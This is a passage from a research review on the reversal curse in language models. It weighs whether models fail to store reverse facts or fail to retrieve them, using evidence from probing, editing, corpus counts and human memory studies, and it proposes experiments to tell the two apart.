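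A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Kim and colleagues also edited the models. They replaced one woman's husband with another man and checked whether the model named her as his wife. Both models learned the edit, but only the successful one consistently applied it to the reverse fact and to the children's father. Across models, the probe's accuracy closely tracked how well edits spread (R² = 0.94). This result fits retrieval asymmetry, although it came from a model that didn't have the reversal curse.

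The distances found by Coda-Forno and colleagues also can't show whether the two directions share a matrix. When a model uses M to go from wife to husband, its internal state should resemble the husband's vector, and when it goes the other way, its state should resemble the wife's. These vectors need not be any closer than those of two strangers. The forward and reverse activations could therefore be far apart, and a linear probe could fail to connect them, even if one matrix produced both.

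The family experiment was easier than recalling arbitrary pairs because everyone in a family shared a middle and last name, which narrowed the candidates, and a model could sometimes infer a father from other relatives. Kim and colleagues say it is still unknown whether large pretrained models contain similar structures. The one-way edits in GPT models suggest that those models lack such structures for many facts, but ROME changes the weights differently from the fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues used.

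### One entity in two roles

To use a fact in both directions, a model has to treat Pfeiffer as the same person whether it reads her name or predicts it. Wang and Sun (2025) propose in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that transformers fail to connect these two roles. They call this a binding problem, the cognitive science term for the difficulty of combining separate pieces of information about one thing.

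They began by giving each entity and relation a single vector instead of a name made of several tokens. The training set stated many facts in both directions, but it stated facts about a separate group of entities in only one direction. Ordinary transformers learned to reverse the facts about this second group. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. These figures are a little high because the researchers reported each model's best test score during training.

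These models answered reverse questions about facts they had seen in only one direction, which contradicts the strict form of the co-occurrence account. Had they failed, ordinary left-to-right training would have been to blame. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, accuracy fell to 0.0% in every version of the standard model they tried.

They suggest two causes. One is inconsistency, meaning that the network may represent a name differently when reading it than when about to predict it. This resembles the hypothesis of Grosse and colleagues about lower and upper layers.

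The other proposed cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another. Let a and b be the vectors for two entities, which a layer builds from activations α and β. Wang and Sun calculate that a training step of size η changes the first vector by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b,

where L is the training loss. The second term is the interference. It disappears only if the activations don't overlap, but people with similar names are likely to have overlapping ones.

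To test these ideas, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts a representation of the next entity instead of the tokens in its name. The model therefore uses the same kind of representation for reading and predicting, and this restored a good deal of reverse recall. Performance fell in deeper models and when more entities shared a first or last name, which is consistent with entanglement. Adding a memory layer that keeps entities separate improved performance considerably. The same layer didn't help a standard transformer, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle.

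These experiments show that changing how a network represents entities can remove the curse, but not that a failure of binding causes it in existing language models. Wang and Sun present the latter as a conjecture. Their design also required them to know in advance where the network would represent each entity.

If they are right, storage and retrieval are harder to tell apart. A model might learn something about Pfeiffer that it can use when her name is the answer but not when her name is in the prompt. This could be described as a stored fact that her name fails to retrieve, or as a missing link between two representations of her. A useful test would be to copy the representation the model forms when it is about to predict "Pfeiffer" into the position where it processes her name. If the model then output "Cruise", the fact would already have been stored.

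Wang and Sun's results also appear to conflict with those of Coda-Forno and colleagues, whose next-token models failed on three-token facts even though each entity was a single token. The two experiments used different numbers of entities and relations, and Wang and Sun trained for three million steps. Kim and colleagues' models succeeded or failed depending on weight decay and the random starting point, so one small model's failure is poor evidence that other models must also fail.

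### Different parameters for different questions

Large pretrained models also seem to use different weights for the same fact depending on the kind of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) studied facts such as France's capital in formats including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

They first followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B. If all formats drew on one record, a model that knew a fact in one format should have known it in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, the model did not know the fact in the other format. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

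The researchers then searched four other OLMo and Gemma models for the smallest sets of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that supported one fact in one format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. When the researchers hid the country's name but copied in the activations the set had produced for the original question, the model regained 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy.

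These findings make it less likely that large models store each fact in one place, available for any question. However, Elhelo and colleagues didn't compare forward with reverse questions. Finding that one set of weights supported both would have favoured retrieval asymmetry. Finding separate sets would have been less conclusive, because even two questions in the same direction can depend on different weights.

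Their method also rewarded sets that affected one format but not the others, so it shows that such sets exist, but not that the formats share nothing else. Some of the neurons might turn a question into a key instead of storing the answer. Elhelo and colleagues say that their results don't show how many sets of weights encode a fact, and that a set can restore an answer without containing the whole fact.

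They also found a possible reason why reasoning helps. In one test with Gemma-2-9B, switching off the weights for a question's own format reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the weights for another format reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. Reasoning seems to let a model reach a fact through weights it wouldn't otherwise use for that question.

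### The conflict with the behavioural evidence

Calderon and colleagues concluded that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. The internal measurements appear to contradict this, but most of the evidence on both sides is consistent with a model that stores only the forward link. Forward lookup could explain the multiple-choice scores and some of the benefit of thinking. The edits to diffusion models similarly improved yes-or-no judgements but not reverse recall.

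The clearer disagreement is over whether differently worded prompts use the same stored facts. Jang and colleagues restored a model's missing capitals by copying in the internal state from another prompt, so different prompts must have been able to draw on the same stored capitals. Elhelo and colleagues found different weights for different formats. Both could be right if many of those weights prepare the question for a shared lookup. In that case, finding separate weights for forward and reverse questions wouldn't prove that the model stores two copies of the fact.

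The two bodies of evidence also cover different models and facts. Calderon and colleagues tested large pretrained models on natural facts. The internal studies that examined direction used invented facts, small models or edits. None measured the internal activity of a large autoregressive model as it failed a reverse question about a natural fact.

With an open model, researchers could choose facts that its training text states in only one order, then train a probe to look for the missing answer in the model's representation of the name in the reverse question. They would need to test the probe on pairs it hadn't trained on, since it might otherwise learn the answers itself. They would also need to strengthen any signal it found and check whether the model then gave the right answer, because information that has no effect on the output could be incidental. If it did, it would be hard to argue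 that the reverse link had never formed. A negative result would be less decisive, because the model might represent the answer in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

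## Whether corpus counts can separate storage from retrieval

Even perfect counts of word order might not reveal whether a model lacks a reverse link or has stored the fact and can't reach it. Two simple models of recall show why. Let f be the forward exposure count for a fact and r its reverse exposure count. Assume that the chance of learning something from x passages is

g(x) = 1 − exp(−x/50),

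which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Fifty passages give a 63% chance and 150 give 95%. (The formula and the number 50 are invented for illustration.)

On the storage view, only reverse passages create the reverse link, so

reverse recall = g(r).

On the retrieval view, passages in either order help the model store one shared fact, but only reverse passages teach it to reach that fact from the reverse cue:

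reverse recall = g(f + r) · g(r).

In the invented corpus used earlier to compare measures of association, 350 passages name a celebrity before a parent and 50 name the parent first. The storage model gives a 63% chance of naming the celebrity from the parent. The retrieval model also gives 63%. With 400 passages about the pair, the chance that the network has stored the fact is 99.97%, so the result depends almost entirely on the 63% chance of retrieving it.

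Both models predict that reverse recall rises with r and fails completely when r is zero, however large f is. Therefore, neither a rise with r nor the near-zero accuracy in the controlled experiments can show which model is correct.

### The effect of forward text

The models disagree about whether forward passages help with reverse questions. The table keeps r at 50 and varies f.

| Forward passages | Reverse recall, storage model | Reverse recall, retrieval model |
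|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 40% |
| 20 | 63% | 48% |
| 50 | 63% | 55% |
| 100 | 63% | 60% |
| 350 | 63% | 63% |

A useful test would therefore compare facts that have the same reverse count but different forward counts. In the retrieval model, reverse recall is g(r)² with no forward text and approaches g(r) as forward text accumulates. Forward text can help most when r is about 35, where it can raise recall from 25% to 50%. With fewer reverse passages, the cue rarely works, and with more, the language model can store the fact without forward text.

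A study would need about 160 facts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 48% and 63% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need far more if storage were already near its ceiling, as it seems to be for the facts on which Calderon and colleagues tested frontier models. If extra forward text raised the chance of storage from 95% to 98%, reverse recall would rise only from 60% to 62%, and detecting that difference would take more than 10,000 facts per group.

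Smaller models leave more room for an effect because they fail to encode more facts. Gemma3 failed to encode 85% of the same facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Its training text isn't public, but OLMo's is, so small OLMo models or early OLMo checkpoints would work instead.

Finding no effect wouldn't refute the retrieval view. The formulas assume that storing a fact takes as many passages as learning to use a cue. If storage needed only a fifth as many, 50 reverse passages would store the fact 99% of the time on their own, and adding forward passages would make almost no difference.

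### Why a positive effect would be ambiguous

Forward counts track fame, so an apparent effect of forward text might come from the related facts that surround famous names.

Counting errors can produce the same pattern. Suppose a search misses one reverse passage for every ten forward passages it finds, perhaps because the missed passages use nicknames. If two facts both have a counted r of 50 but have forward counts of 20 and 350, their true reverse counts are 52 and 85. The storage model then predicts reverse recall of 65% and 82%. This gap is slightly larger than the one the retrieval model predicts from correct counts, even though forward text has no effect on reverse recall in the storage model.

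Forward text might also make the answer easier to produce. Grosse and colleagues found that passages in the wrong order still helped a little by making the name itself more likely. That small increase might be enough for a model with a weak reverse link to produce the answer.

Forward lookup is another possibility. Suppose a model that lacks the reverse link has a 20% chance of thinking of the right person by some other route, and can then confirm the guess by recalling forward. Its reverse recall is

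g(r) + [1 − g(r)] · 0.2 · g(f),

which rises with f although the network stores only separate links.

| Forward passages | Reverse passages | Storage | Storage with forward lookup | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| 350 | 0 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 50 | 63% | 66% | 48% |
| 350 | 50 | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Forward text improves recall under both forward lookup and retrieval asymmetry when a fact has 50 reverse passages, but only under forward lookup when it has none. A study should therefore include facts with no reverse passages and test whether forward text improves recall of them. This comparison assumes that a cue never works without practice, which fits the results for invented celebrities but may not hold for natural facts.

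### The precedent from human memory

Psychologists faced a similar problem with pairs of words. A subject studies a pair such as "absence–hollow" and later has to supply one word when given the other. On one theory, the subject forms two links, one in each direction, that can differ in strength. On the other, known as associative symmetry, the pair becomes a single unit that either word can bring back.

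Asch and Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that associations are symmetric. They said subjects did better in the forward direction because the procedure had made them practise producing the second word, which made it more available. The fine-tuned models of Lampinen and colleagues had a comparable bias towards names that had served as answers.

Average recall scores couldn't settle the dispute because, as Kahana (2002) showed mathematically in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, each theory can produce the results the other predicts. Two separate links give equal recall in both directions if their average strengths are equal, and a single symmetric association can give unequal recall if one word has more competing associates, which interfere when that word is the cue.

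Kahana therefore tested every pair twice. Fifteen students studied lists of 12 noun pairs, and the second test of each pair ran either in the same direction as the first or in the opposite one. He measured the agreement between the tests with Yule's Q:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Here a is the number of pairs that subjects got right on both tests, d is the number they got wrong on both, and b and c are the numbers they got right on only one of the tests. Q is zero when the two tests' results are unrelated and close to 1 when subjects recall nearly the same pairs each time.

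Average recall was about 57% in both directions. Q was 0.91 when the direction changed between tests and 0.88 when it stayed the same, so success in one direction predicted success in the other about as well as it predicted success on a second test in the same direction. Kahana concluded that people form either a single association or two links whose strengths are almost perfectly correlated.

The same correlation would be harder to interpret in a language model. Kahana paired his words at random, but natural facts differ in fame, and more famous facts tend to have higher f and r. Suppose half the facts in a test have f = 350 and r = 100, and the other half have f = 20 and r = 5. In the storage model, the two links for any given fact form independently, yet Q across all these facts is 0.90, only because the test mixes well-known facts with obscure ones.

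A low correlation wouldn't prove separate storage either. Suppose f = r = 20 for every fact, and forward recall in the retrieval model is g(f + r) · g(f). One stored fact serves both directions, but each cue can fail separately, so Q is only 0.48. Rehani and Caplan (2011) similarly found a lower correlation in people when each word belonged to two pairs, even between tests in the same direction, which suggests interference during retrieval.

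Matching facts on both counts would remove much of the effect of fame. Researchers could also hold each fact's fame constant by training many copies of a model on the same text and correlating forward and reverse recall of that fact across the copies. A clearly positive correlation would be evidence against independent links, but researchers would still have to rule out forward lookup and differences in how well each copy had learned overall.

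A later experiment on people comes closer to the forward-count test because it measures whether practice in one direction helps recall in the other. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested participants on each pair repeatedly, switching the direction each time and showing the right answer after each attempt. In their second experiment, accuracy on unrelated pairs rose by 24 percentage points between the first test and the second, which ran in the opposite direction. Accuracy on related pairs such as "bird–flock" rose by only 3 points, which wasn't significant. Accuracy on the related pairs then rose by 9 points when the third test returned to the original direction.

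Popov and colleagues conclude that people store unrelated pairs as one association and related pairs as two. Facts about parents and children are also meaningful relations with a direction, so human memory may offer little precedent for storing each one as a single association.

Ordinary text also resembles a sequence more than a set of pairs. Caplan et al. (2006) contrast the symmetric recall of word pairs with memory for lists of 19 words. Kahana notes that when people recall a list in any order, they are about twice as likely to go from one word to the next word on the list as to the previous one.

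### Finding the right facts in natural text

Berglund and colleagues suggested using entity linking to find facts that a corpus states in only one direction. Entity linking software identifies the person or thing each mention refers to.

After finding the mentions, someone still has to check what each passage states. This is manageable for a fact with a few hundred passages, but for a fact with 10,000, reading a sample isn't enough. If none of 300 sampled passages states the fact in reverse, as many as 1% of all the passages could still do so. Those 100 passages would be enough for 86% recall in the storage model.

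Measuring the effect of forward text also requires facts that have some reverse passages and are matched on entity frequency. For example, researchers might find two mothers whose names each appear 500 times and whose children's names each appear 5,000 times. For each pair, 35 passages name the mother before the child, but the child comes first in 20 passages for one pair and 200 for the other. If the model more reliably names the child of the mother with 200 such passages, and the same pattern holds across hundreds of comparisons, fame is unlikely to explain the difference, but forward lookup still could.

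Researchers could use successive checkpoints of an open model to make each fact its own control, since the names keep the same length and meaning while the counts grow. They could compare the change in reverse recall between two checkpoints with how many forward and reverse passages the model was trained on in between. But more text of every kind accumulates about famous people, so the two counts would still tend to grow together.

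*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) used a design of this kind for a different purpose. It measured how much OLMo-7B's preference for right answers over wrong ones changed between 83 billion and 2.457 trillion training tokens, then tried to predict the change from how often two- and three-word sequences ending in each answer appeared in a sample of the training text. The sample had 25.7 billion tokens, about 1% of those used to train the model in that interval. A study of reverse order would have to search the full training text, because a sample of that size would contain only about half a passage on average for a fact with 50 reverse passages in the full text.

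### Changing the training text

Retraining a model on altered text gives much better control. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, restarted OLMo 2 models from early checkpoints and replaced selected documents before repeating the next 150 or 500 training steps. They chose facts, such as France's capital, that the original model had first learned during those steps.

Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object reduced accuracy on the chosen facts, but accuracy remained 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer for each relation. It fell to that baseline only when the replacement covered every document that mentioned either name, which changed 17% to 44% of the text. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Moving documents that mentioned both names to an earlier point in training helped the models learn the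 facts sooner.

Documents that mention only one of the names therefore seem to contribute to learning, although replacing so much text could have had other effects. A study of forward counts would need to hold the number of these documents constant, or it might mistake their effect for the effect of the two names appearing together.

Nadkarni and colleagues ignored word order and asked only forward questions, but their method could test the two models of recall. Researchers could replace the documents that name the celebrity first, keep those that name the parent first, and then ask for the celebrity. The replacements should mention each name as often as the originals did, but never both together. Reverse recall should drop under the retrieval model and stay the same under the storage model.

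Their scoring method would suit this test because it compares the probabilities of possible answers without listing those answers in the prompt, which blocks the easiest form of forward lookup. Early checkpoints are also a good choice because many facts are still well below the storage ceiling, but this period is short. By step 3,000, the 7-billion-parameter model already answered correctly on at least 80% of the facts it learned in its first 30,000 steps.

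Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different results each time they repeated identical training steps, which they attribute to the way training is spread across processors. They therefore trained five copies for each condition, but a reverse effect might be small enough that detecting it would require more copies.

### Inserting facts in a known order

With invented facts, researchers can set both the forward and reverse counts. They could randomly give each fact 20 or 350 forward passages and 0 or 35 reverse passages. Facts with few forward passages would need extra text that mentions the two names separately, so that every name appeared equally often. Fame could then not explain a forward effect, and researchers could use the facts with no reverse passages to test whether the model was using forward lookup.

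Researchers could adapt the celebrity dataset of Berglund and colleagues, which already describes some celebrities in both orders, for a small version of this experiment.

The nearest existing result is from Kitouni and colleagues, who fine-tuned Mistral 7B on forward-order passages and found its reverse accuracy almost unchanged. The retrieval model would predict an improvement if pretraining had already included some training on the reverse cues. The result is only weak evidence for storage asymmetry, because nobody knows how much of that training Mistral had received, and it could recall few of the facts even in the forward direction.

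When facts are inserted during pretraining, a count of the passages doesn't show how recently the model saw them. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes an experiment by Chang, Park and colleagues, who added new facts to OLMo's training text about every 100 steps, starting from early, middle and late checkpoints. The model's confidence in a fact jumped after each exposure and then faded, more slowly when the passages were paraphrases than when they were exact repeats. Fifty recent reverse passages may therefore improve recall more than fifty old ones, and a simple count would miss this difference in natural text too.

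Training on a document once has a small but measurable effect on the probability a model assigns to it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted documents once into OLMo 2's training and compared each with a similar unseen document. Across 4,832 pairs, the inserted document's log-probability rose by an average of 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's, or about 2% in probability. That effect is large enough relative to the noise that fewer than 20 pairs would usually suffice to detect it. If training on forward text had a tenth of that effect on the reverse answer, detecting it would take about 1,600 pairs, which is feasible.

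However, the trace can disappear during training. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), inserted text had an effect of about 0.04 nats at step 249. By the end of training, no effect was detectable, though one of the original size would have been. Researchers would therefore have to test the facts soon after inserting them or keep repeating the passages.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to control how well a model knows a fact. While training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the researchers inserted paraphrases of four fictional texts and adjusted the number of paraphrases according to how well the model answered questions about the texts. They estimate that the model needed about 0.003% of its training data to learn one text's content robustly. A reversal experiment could use the same method to hold forward recall at 20% for some facts and 80% for others, while giving every fact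 35 reverse passages. This would keep storage below its ceiling, where the retrieval model predicts the clearest effect.

### Combining counts with other tests

Counts are more informative when researchers also ask several kinds of question about the same facts. The table shows which counts should affect results on each test if storage is incomplete and entity frequency is constant.

| Test | Storage view | Retrieval view |
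|---|---|---|
| Naming A from B | r | f and r, but only if r is above zero |
| Choosing A from a list | f and r, because of forward lookup | f and r |
| Likelihood of A given B | r | f and r, but only if r is above zero |
| Likelihood of A given B and a partial hint | r | f and r, possibly even if r is zero |

Recognition is the least useful test here, since both views predict that forward text will help.

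The partial hint, such as A's first initial, is most useful for facts that the corpus states in only one order, because both views predict that B alone will fail to produce A. If the model, given B and the hint, favours A over equally common names with the same initial, and this preference grows with f, then it must have stored something from the forward text that B can help retrieve, unless it is trying out names internally.

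If the hint has no effect at any value of f, storage asymmetry is the simpler explanation, although a better hint might have worked. The result could also depend on when researchers run the test. Berglund and colleagues note that a model might in principle learn to store facts symmetrically after enough experience of text that states facts both ways. An effect of forward text could therefore appear only at a later checkpoint, so a single early test wouldn't be enough.
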